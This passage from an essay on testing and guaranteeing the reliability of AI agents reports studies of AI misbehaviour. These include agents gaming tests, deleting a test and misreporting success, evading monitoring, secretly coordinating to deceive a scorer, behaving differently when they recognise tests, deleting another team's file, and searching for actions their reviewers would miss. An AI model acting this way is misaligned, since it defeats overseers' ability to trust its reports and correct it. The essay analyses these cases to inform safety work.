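where *a* and *b* describe the observer's prior belief about the failure rate. For an observer who starts out ignorant, they arrive at the simpler formula *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is the case *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. After 1,000 clean hours, such an observer should expect only a 50:50 chance of another 1,000.

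The number *b* works like failure-free hours that the observer credits to the system before the test. If *a* = 1, the system has an even chance of surviving another *b* + *t*₀ hours. An observer who wants *b* + *t*₀ to be a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must therefore start with *b* = 999,000, which means believing almost the whole claim before the test.

Such a belief would need its own evidence, such as a developer's record of meeting the reliability targets for all its earlier products. With no prior knowledge of the success rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product will also succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes and no failures, so ten successes justify about 92%. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and they know of no good measure of similarity for software. They found that combining a good record with a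 long test without failures helps, but not dramatically.

They accept that some software is extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year until a major outage in 1990. But they conclude that nobody can know a new system is that reliable until people have used it for a very long time.

### Conformal prediction

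The company could also ask for an error margin on each payment. Conformal prediction provides one for any model, however it works. The company takes *n* invoices that played no part in the agent's training and records how far the agent's amount was from the right one in each case. It then sorts these errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

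where α is the share of misses it will accept. If this error is *q*, the margin for the next invoice is the agent's amount plus or minus *q*.

For example, with 999 invoices and α = 1%, *k* is 990. If the 990th smallest error is $4, the right amount for the next invoice has at least a 99% chance of being within $4 of the agent's amount. The proof assumes only that the invoices are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 999 old invoices and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the smallest 990.

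This guarantee holds on average over invoices and over the samples the company might have drawn. An unlucky sample can give a margin that is too narrow. The margin can also fail much more often for some kinds of invoice. If 2% of invoices involve credit notes, a margin could contain the right amount for only 60% of these and 99.9% of the rest, and still be right for more than 99% overall. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which fails if suppliers change their billing systems after the company collects its sample.

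Conformal prediction still needs large samples. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the company needs at least 9,999 invoices. With fewer, *k* is greater than *n*, and the method can give only an infinitely wide margin. The rule of three requires about three times as many invoices, 30,000, but the conformal guarantee is weaker because it averages over lucky and unlucky samples.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

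Language models usually generate text by sampling words at random, and a developer can see each word's probability. Even a harmless answer can therefore provide information about how likely a harmful one was. Several methods use this information to estimate failure rates far below 3/*n*.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with a given unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test will probably miss. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for high scores the share *S* of queries scoring above ψ roughly follows

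ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit this line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to estimate the score that only one query in, say, 10,000 would exceed.

They tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by far more than a factor of ten. These errors are acceptable for deciding where to look for problems, but large for a decision that depends on the forecast itself. The method also assumes that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution.

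Newer methods estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given query more directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often. They sample answers from it and multiply each harmful one by the ratio

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model.

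The average of these weighted results estimates the original model's harm rate. This technique is called importance sampling. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original model would most likely have included no harmful ones. In general, importance sampling will probably underestimate the harm rate if the unsafe version rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original does give.

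Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version. They pause at intervals and shift sampling towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, judging by the model's internal activity. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. Neither method shows which queries people will send, so a developer still needs a realistic sample of queries.

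### Does the test resemble real use?

Daniels and Tudor object to the assumption that software fails with the same probability each time it runs. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each reveals little about what happens in the second hour. Short tests could also reveal little about an AI agent that keeps notes or a long conversation history, because its later decisions depend on what it has accumulated.

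Littlewood accepts that a faulty program will fail whenever the same circumstances recur. But he argues that failures in use are still random, and must be described with probabilities, because nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise. This justifies using statistics, but an unrepresentative sample can still mislead. The leap-day fault escapes detection because four years of ordinary dates don't include a leap day. Attackers make the sample even less representative because they search for failures and choose inputs that a random sample would rarely contain.

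An AI agent's failure rate under one set of instructions may be far from its rate under another. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles that they could solve honestly or by cheating, for instance by looking up the answer online. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

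The choice of model matters even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Models from the same family can differ a lot. Gray Swan measured 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, so a company that switches from one to the other can't carry over its test results.

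Even the low rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The testers ran each variant five times, but repeats don't show how a model would behave in a scenario outside the 25 they tested. Even if those 25 were a random sample from a wider population and a model never cheated in any of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of scenarios in which it would cheat would be about 11%. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them, so the rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat in a particular office.

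### Do agents fail independently?

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that this assumption can fail badly for agents that work together. The agents had to write code, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7% violated this instruction, compared with 33% of those in teams that shared a record of their work, in the first round, when the record was still empty.

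Vaid found that the cause was a sentence telling only the teams that passing the visible tests was enough to get code accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Cheating then spread through the shared record. According to Newsroom America, 94% of agents cheated after seeing another agent's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. A company that tested its agents one at a time would have missed both effects.

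Agents may also communicate when the testers don't expect it. Faisal describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Shared information makes a sample less informative than the same number of independent trials. In the extreme case where 1,000 agents work in ten teams and all members of a team behave alike, the test amounts to ten trials. If no failures occur, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26% instead of 0.3%.

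Independence also matters if the company uses a second AI model to check the first. Butler and Finelli analysed a similar design in which three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, at least two will fail together in about 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 10⁸ hours. Without independence, the probability of failure could be as high as 1% per hour.

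In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood explains that programmers make similar mistakes and that some inputs are difficult for everybody. If one AI model misreads a smudged total, another could easily misread it too. Showing that joint failures are rare enough requires testing for them directly, which takes as many trials as testing a single, equally reliable system.

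### Can testers recognise a failure?

A test is clean only if nobody overlooked a failure. If checkers catch 80% of wrong payments of every type, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000 for the 30,000 invoices. This correction doesn't work if the checkers always miss a certain type of mistake.

Cheating is especially hard to count because agents often take shortcuts in order to pass the check. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. He instead builds tasks with planted loopholes, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

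Asking the agent doesn't solve the problem either, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and said it was wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's cheating rates for three OpenAI models as 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, over 475 runs each. If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

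### Do models behave the same way in tests?

Suppose the agent double-checks its figures and makes no mistakes when it recognises a test, but gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong when it thinks the invoice is real. If it never recognised a test, a trial on 30,000 invoices would produce about 30 mistakes. If it recognised 99% of the test invoices, it would treat only 300 as real and would have a 74% chance of making no mistakes. After a trial with no mistakes, the company would announce a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of the true rate. Adding more tests would help only if the agent failed to recognise some of them.

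Investigators often can't tell what an agent believed about its situation. In August 2026, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* covered an incident at AISI in which an agent acted in the real world during a test. The researchers were not sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional. An agent that mistakes real systems for a test could do more damage than its developers expect, and one that recognises a test could hide a problem. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, so neither possibility is easy to rule out.

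Records of real use avoid the problem of agents recognising tests, but they become available only after people have started relying on the agent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. If the sessions are independent, the margin of error due to chance is only about 0.3 percentage points for each rate. The choice of sessions is probably a larger source of error. They came from a public dataset and from the coding agents used at Transluce, the organisation that ran the study, and other users may give their agents very different work.

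## How much useful behaviour does each approach give up, and what lies between them?

A guarantee reduces a system's usefulness if it forbids behaviour that would have been safe or makes the system perform worse. The invoice agent's check against the approved list prevents hazard A, a payment to an account that no person has approved, but it also holds up payments to honest suppliers who have just changed banks. Conservative methods reduce usefulness a lot. For example, a collision alarm that allows for every possible manoeuvre will go off on many flights that were never in danger.

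### A firm limit with a good average

The commuter who had to choose between car, bicycle and train can measure in minutes what a guarantee makes her give up. If she must never take more than 60 minutes, she has to give up the car, which averages 33 minutes, for the bicycle, which always takes 45. The guarantee therefore seems to add 12 minutes to her average trip.

In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) give a better plan. The commuter tries the train, and if it is delayed three times in a row, she goes home and takes the bicycle. The trip never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.45, so the guarantee adds about four and a half minutes to her average trip instead of 12.

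Finding such a plan is called the beyond worst-case problem. The designer provides a game, a probability model of how the environment usually behaves, and two thresholds. The strategy must meet the first threshold whatever the environment does, and the second on average if the environment follows the model. The first guarantee doesn't depend on the probabilities. If the trains are less punctual than the model predicts, the commuter's average journey takes longer, but she still arrives within the hour.

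The commuter's plan needs memory, because otherwise she would make the same choice every time she was at home, and after giving up on the train she would go straight back to the station. When only the worst case or only the average matters, this kind of problem always has an optimal strategy that doesn't need memory.

For journeys, Bruyère and colleagues find the best plan in two steps:

1. Make a separate copy of each place for each possible elapsed time, so that "at the station after 5 minutes" and "at the station after 11 minutes" are different states. Delete every state from which the commuter can no longer be sure of arriving in time.
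2. Treat what remains as an MDP, and find the strategy with the lowest average time.

Every plan that survives the first step meets the limit, so the second step only has to consider the average. But the method can need many copies of each place, up to 60 for a limit of 60 minutes and up to 3,600 if the same limit is measured in seconds. Its running time is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it grows with the size of the limit and not just with the number of digits in it. Solving for the worst case or the average alone takes only polynomial time, but the combined problem is NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

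A worst-case guarantee can sacrifice much less useful behaviour when the goal is a long-run average. Bruyère and colleagues show that in some parts of a game, the system can guarantee the worst case with almost no loss in average performance. It plays the strategy with the best average for *K* steps and keeps a running total. If the total falls short of the target, it plays the safest strategy for *L* steps to make up the difference. As *K* grows, a shortfall becomes exponentially less likely, while *L* needs to grow only polynomially, so the average can come as close as the designer likes to the best one possible without the guarantee.

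This could work for a limit on the invoice agent's average processing cost, because a cheap week can make up for an expensive one. It wouldn't work for hazard A, because paying later invoices correctly doesn't recover money already sent to a fraudster.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A classical shield blocks every action that makes a violation possible when the agent could have avoided it, even if the chance is tiny. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced a more tolerant kind for environments that follow an MDP. An algorithm computes the risk of each action, which is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows an action if

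δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, for example, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may do anything.

A δ-shield doesn't limit the total risk, because it evaluates each action separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. At each choice, the agent can either act safely or take an extra 10% risk. Suppose the limit on the total risk is 20%. Taking one extra risk brings the total to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both brings it to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. The δ-shield compares a risk of 19% with one of 10% at each choice, so it allows both extra risks or neither.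 A shield can allow exactly one only if it keeps track of what the agent did earlier.

### Why a shield can't be both safe and fully permissive

Even a shield with a perfect memory can't do everything a designer would want. Heck and colleagues proved that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield has both of these properties:

- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shield keeps the probability of a violation within the limit.
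- **Permissiveness:** if the agent's policy already keeps within the limit, the shield never changes its actions.

When the limit is zero, a classical shield has both.

The proof uses a small example, which translates easily into invoices. One invoice arrives, and it is equally likely to be domestic or foreign. The agent can check the amount, in which case it pays correctly, or guess, in which case it always pays the wrong amount. The company accepts a 50% chance of a wrong payment. (The proof works for other limits too.) There are four simple policies:

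| Domestic invoice | Foreign invoice | Chance of a wrong payment | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Check | 0% | Yes |
| Guess | Check | 50% | Yes |
| Check | Guess | 50% | Yes |
| Guess | Guess | 100% | No |

Suppose a domestic invoice arrives and the agent tries to guess. If the shield blocks the guess, it interferes with the second policy, which is safe. If it allows the guess, it must block guesses on foreign invoices, because otherwise an agent following the fourth policy would be certain to pay the wrong amount. But then it interferes with the third policy, which is also safe.

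The chance of a wrong payment depends partly on what the agent would have done with the other kind of invoice, and the shield never observes that. The theorem wouldn't apply to a shield that could inspect the agent's whole policy. For a large neural network, however, that would require working out what the network would do in every situation, and the main attraction of shields is that they make this unnecessary.

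Designers can keep either the limit on risk or the freedom given to safe policies, and weaken the other. An optimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that didn't arise. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let an unsafe one exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield instead calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in those situations. This always keeps risk within the limit, but in the experiments the shield allowed no more behaviour than a classical one.

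Heck and colleagues recommend saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the invoice example, one saturated shield allows guesses only on domestic invoices and another allows them only on foreign ones, so somebody has to decide where the agent may take risks.

To approximate a saturated shield, the researchers start with a classical shield and go through a log of the agent's past choices. They allow each choice if even the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order of the log matters, because allowing an early choice can leave too little room under the limit to allow a more useful one later.

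They tested the shields on four simulated tasks: walking along a slippery corridor with a pit, managing the power of a battery-driven device, and two drone deliveries. The table gives the results for agents that pursued reward without regard to safety, with a risk limit of 20%. The δ-shield here is a variant that allows a fixed increase in risk. The original blocks every risky action when the safest action has no risk, as in these tasks.

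| Task | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed by classical shield | Choices allowed by δ-shield (risk) | Choices allowed by shield built from a log (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% (12.5%) | 96.8% (12.5%) |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | about 100% (47.9%) | 90.8% (9.7%) |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 20.7% | about 100% (24.0%) | 65.6% (20.0%) |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% (13.9%) | 74.3% (20.0%) |

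In the corridor, the agent stayed within the limit without any shield, but the classical shield still blocked 98% of its choices. The δ-shield exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks. On the large drone map, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the shield built from a log, but its design did not guarantee this.

The advantage over classical shields shrank when the limit was stricter. With a 1% limit, the shield built from a log allowed 21.8% of the same agent's choices on the small drone map, compared with 20.7% for the classical shield. On the large map, both allowed 16.0%. An agent trained to be cautious gained much more on the small map, where the share of its choices allowed rose from 55.4% to 83.0%. Four small simulations can't show how general this is, but they suggest that tolerating a very small risk may not give much more freedom to an agent that keeps trying dangerous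 things.

### An opponent that chooses probabilities

The shields in those experiments were built from exact probabilities, which designers seldom know. They can often estimate a range for each probability instead. In an interval MDP, the next state is still random, but an opponent picks the probabilities from those ranges. The opponent can make a rare event somewhat more likely, but can't make it certain unless its range includes 100%.

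Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the ranges from a fixed set of past data. If an action appears *N* times in the data, they take the estimated probability of each outcome and add a margin on either side of

√( ln(2/*e*) / (2*N*) ),

where *e* is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the range. Suppose the invoice agent misread 20 out of 200 smudged scans. With *e* = 5%, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 19.6%. With 2,000 errors in 20,000 scans, the range would be 9.0% to 11.0%. A model with many probabilities needs wider ranges, because the designer has to divide the total allowance for error among them.

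The next decision is which end of the estimated probability range to use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action that leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30%, so it blocks the action even if the true probability is a safe 12%. An optimistic shield uses the 10%, so it allows the action even if the true probability is a dangerous 28%.

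More data would narrow the range, but a robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting it. Brorholt and colleagues found that a strict shield could keep an agent away from large parts of its environment, even where the actions were safe. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield in a small share of its steps, which adds some danger during training.

Robustness didn't always make the final policy safer either. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, the agent found a mediocre route early. It had little data about the alternatives, so their ranges stayed wide and the shield kept the agent on the route it knew.

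The effect of robustness on performance depends on how much data there is. In Frozen Lake, a game where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, Galesloot and colleagues found that shielded agents trained on small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With large datasets, they did as well as agents without a shield. But a guarantee can also improve performance when data is scarce. Across the four test problems, shielded agents trained on little data did better on average than unshielded ones, because the unshielded agents made so many dangerous mistakes.

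Like the δ-shield, the method doesn't limit the total risk of a run, because it keeps the calculation manageable by ignoring the risks that the agent has already taken.

### An opponent with a few disturbances

Designers can also limit how often the opponent may interfere. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, describe a drone flying past trees. The shortest route works in calm air, but a single gust could push the drone into a branch. A slightly longer route leaves enough room to survive one gust. If gusts are rare, a probability model could rate the two routes as about equally safe, while an opponent that controlled the wind at every moment might make both unsafe.

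The breaking point of a strategy is the smallest number of disturbances that can push its probability of success below the required level. Finding it involves solving a game in which each state includes a count of the disturbances the opponent has left, so a limit of *k* disturbances requires about *k* + 1 copies of the original game.

The number of disturbances needed to break a strategy can be measured as a worst case or as an average, and the two can differ a lot. Grover and colleagues give an example in which an opponent limited to one disturbance per run can't break the strategy, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. But an opponent that sometimes uses one disturbance and sometimes two can break it with an average of only 1.1. They suggest using the worst-case number for robustness guarantees, because an average can hide rare situations in which a few disturbances are enough.

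The same idea could help with the invoice agent. In the earlier game, revoking one approval at the wrong moment was enough to send a payment to an unlisted account. If the company could accept two such payments a year, it could assume at most two badly timed revocations a year and let the agent work normally.

### A budget for bad luck

The limited opponent has a counterpart in robust optimization, a branch of mathematics about making plans that still work when some of the numbers turn out differently. *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) describes a version called budgeted uncertainty, which Bertsimas and Sim introduced in 2003. Each uncertain cost has an expected value and a highest value. The opponent can raise each cost by a fraction of the gap between the two, but the fractions can add up to no more than a budget Γ. If Γ is 0, every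 cost stays at its expected value, and if Γ equals the number of costs, they can all reach their highest values at once.

For example, suppose a company expects 100 invoices next month, and each may differ from its expected amount by up to $1,000. To be sure of having enough cash, the company needs a reserve of $100,000. If it plans for at most 30 invoices at their highest amounts, it needs only $30,000.

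Bertsimas and Sim also proved how likely such a plan is to fail when chance, and not an opponent, decides the amounts. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives the result for *n* uncertain quantities as

probability of failure ≤ exp( −Γ² / (2*n*) ),

if the quantities are independent, bounded and equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount. With *n* = 100 and Γ = 30, the bound is exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%. The company can therefore cut its reserve by 70% and still have at least a 98.9% chance of being able to pay.

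| Budget Γ out of 100 | Reserve needed | Probability of running short is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | 61% |
| 20 | $20,000 | 14% |
| 30 | $30,000 | 1.1% |
| 40 | $40,000 | 0.03% |
| 65 | $65,000 | less than 1 in a billion |

The 1.1% bound is conservative. If every invoice is either $1,000 too high or $1,000 too low, with equal probability, a reserve of $30,000 falls short only about 0.1% of the time. The reserve needed also shrinks as a share of the worst case as the number of invoices grows. With 10,000 invoices, a reserve of $300,000 gives the same 1.1% bound, and that is only 3% of the worst-case reserve.

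The savings depend heavily on the invoices varying independently. If all 100 are in the same foreign currency, a change in the exchange rate could push them all up together. In the extreme case where they are all $1,000 too high or all $1,000 too low, the $30,000 reserve fails half the time. The worst-case part of the guarantee doesn't need independence, because the reserve is enough whenever the increases total $30,000 or less, whatever caused them.

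### What certified robustness costs in accuracy

Some of the best measurements of how much useful behaviour worst-case guarantees give up come from neural networks that recognise images. An attacker can often make a network give the wrong answer by changing an image so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size, called the radius, can alter the network's answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network gets right and that have such a proof.

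Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain how training can make such proofs possible. Computing exactly how bad the worst change could be is NP-hard, so most methods use an estimate:

loss under a known attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ bound from a proof,

where "loss" measures how wrong the network's answer is. Adversarial training reduces the quantity on the left by training the network on attacked images. Certified training reduces the one on the right.

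A common way to get the bound is to start with the range of values each pixel could have after an attack, then calculate the range for every number in each layer of the network, up to the output. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is higher than the highest possible score for any other, the network has a certificate for that image. The ranges include combinations of values that no real image could produce, and they get wider with each layer, so the proof can fail for an image on which no attack would succeed. Training a network to keep its ranges narrow makes proofs easier, but it often makes the network less accurate on ordinary images.

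Recent certified networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a network that gets 85.4% of unaltered images right on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object. Its certified accuracy is 44.3% at a radius of 0.75. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 categories, the method gets 72.3% of unaltered images right, and its certified accuracy is 32.7% at a radius of 1.5. The best ordinary networks get 99.5% and 91.0% of unaltered images right on these tests, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Part of the gap comes from differences in the networks' size and design, so it overstates the accuracy lost to certification.

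Bunzel tried to separate these effects for 186 networks that had adversarial training. These networks have no certificates, only good results against a standard set of attacks. Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary network of exactly the same design for 90 of them, which had lost between 4.0 and 14.0 percentage points on average, depending on the test. The most robust network on CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.3% of attacked ones. Its accuracy on unaltered images is about six points lower than that of the best ordinary network, which means it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them.

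Some of this loss may be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a theorem about data in which many features each give a weak hint about the right answer. A classifier that averages all the hints is very accurate, but an attacker can fool it by making small changes to all of them at once. Every robust classifier must ignore these hints, so it will be less accurate. The theorem shows only that such data can exist, and real images may not be like this.

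Models lose less accuracy to certification as methods improve. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, both certified and on unaltered images, than the methods in an earlier benchmark. Those methods were also certified, so the result does not show that the loss has disappeared.

For the invoice agent, such a certificate could cover a slightly smudged scan but not a forged invoice, because a fraudster can change far more of the page than any of these radii allow.

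### When statistics are too strict and models too lenient

Statistical bounds can be conservative too. By the rule of three, a company that limits the error rate to 1 in 10,000 could not use even a perfect agent until it had passed tests on 30,000 invoices. Very good agents can also fail such a test by bad luck. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the company's limit, has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 invoices.

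A probability model can instead understate the risk if it leaves out a cause of failure. Suppose a company models bad scans and odd layouts and correctly calculates that they cause 1 wrong payment in 10,000. If credit notes, which the model omits, cause another 10 in 10,000, the true rate is 11 times the calculated one. Running more simulations of the model wouldn't reveal this. Jansen and colleagues note that the validity of their results depends only on the quality of the model.

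Brorholt and colleagues measured a similar error by varying how many steps ahead their shield calculated the risk. In one simulation, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent earned an average reward of 9.57 and ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1% of runs, exactly as it did with no shield at all. When the shield looked ahead at least 100 steps, the reward fell to 5.12 and the violations stopped. In another simulation, where the agent collected rewards near a dangerous gravity well, the change was more gradual:

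| Steps ahead | Average reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Someone who judged these shields by reward alone would have chosen the one that missed most of the danger.

Using ranges instead of exact probabilities doesn't help when the model omits a cause. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which events can follow each action and that the opponent can only vary how likely they are. The beyond worst-case approach is less restrictive because the opponent can also make moves that have zero probability in the model of everyday behaviour. A company could leave forged invoices out of its averages and still have a firm limit that holds against them, provided its engineers had included forgery among the opponent's possible moves.

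## Which hazards justify planning for the worst case?

Worst-case guarantees give up useful behaviour, so a company should ask for them only where a hazard warrants it. People give five main reasons for planning for the worst case:

- something is searching for a way to make the system fail;
- the harm can't be undone, so nobody can learn from it and try again;
- the tolerable failure rate is too low to measure;
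- many copies of the system would fail together;
- nobody has credible probabilities.

The strongest reason to plan for the worst case is an opponent who searches for weaknesses in the system. The other reasons often justify a stricter limit on the probability of harm, but not a requirement that harm never happen.

### An opponent who searches

Suppose one in 10,000 wordings of a forged invoice fools the invoice agent. If forgers chose their wording at random, each forgery would have a 0.01% chance of success. But a forger who can try 30,000 wordings on a private copy of the agent has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then send it to every company that uses the agent. The 0.01% figure is correct for random wordings but greatly understates this forger's chance of success.

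The AI system itself can search for gaps in its safeguards. For example, an agent might have a goal its developers never intended, while ten human reviewers check the actions it proposes. Perhaps only one harmful action in a thousand would get past them. If the agent proposed harmful actions at random, the reviewers would catch nearly all of them. But if it understands the reviewers, it will look for an action they would miss, so the rarity of such actions is no reassurance.

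Alignment researchers sometimes confuse facing an opponent who picks bad options on purpose with facing mostly bad options and no opponent. Some researchers fear, for example, that most of the systems training could produce would pursue unintended goals. Training would then probably produce a bad system, even though the training algorithm doesn't search for one. If half of the likely results were fine, the chance of a good one would be about 50%. A probability describes this risk well, and it makes sense to object that a particular bad outcome is far-fetched. That objection fails against an opponent, who needs only one failure that exists and can be found.

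Experiments on AI defences support this distinction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapted to a defence could defeat all 12 defences studied, although most had looked nearly perfect in earlier tests with fixed attacks. Cryptographers avoid this problem by defining security against every attacker with limited computing power, which is a worst-case guarantee with an explicit assumption.

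Opponents also improve. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and, unlike its earlier networks, no deliberate weakness for an attacker to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

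| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer. AISI reported that in April the best model had finished an easier, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

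These results don't measure the chance of a break-in at a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, past frequencies are a poor guide when the attackers change this fast. A company that judged its risk by GPT-5.6 Sol's record would have counted no successful attacks, and the next models tested succeeded every time.

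The result also affects the proof about hazard A (payments to unapproved accounts), because that proof assumes that only finance staff can edit the approved list. Someone who takes over the company's network can break that assumption, so planning for the worst possible invoice is of limited use if the company is optimistic about its network security.

### Malign and benign failures

Some alignment researchers would reserve worst-case guarantees for malign failures, in which an AI system keeps working competently towards a goal that nobody intended. For example, an agent might learn to hide its errors from auditors because its training rewarded clean audits. These researchers call a failure benign if the system handles an unfamiliar situation badly. A benign failure can still do harm, as when an agent falls for a forged invoice and pays a criminal.

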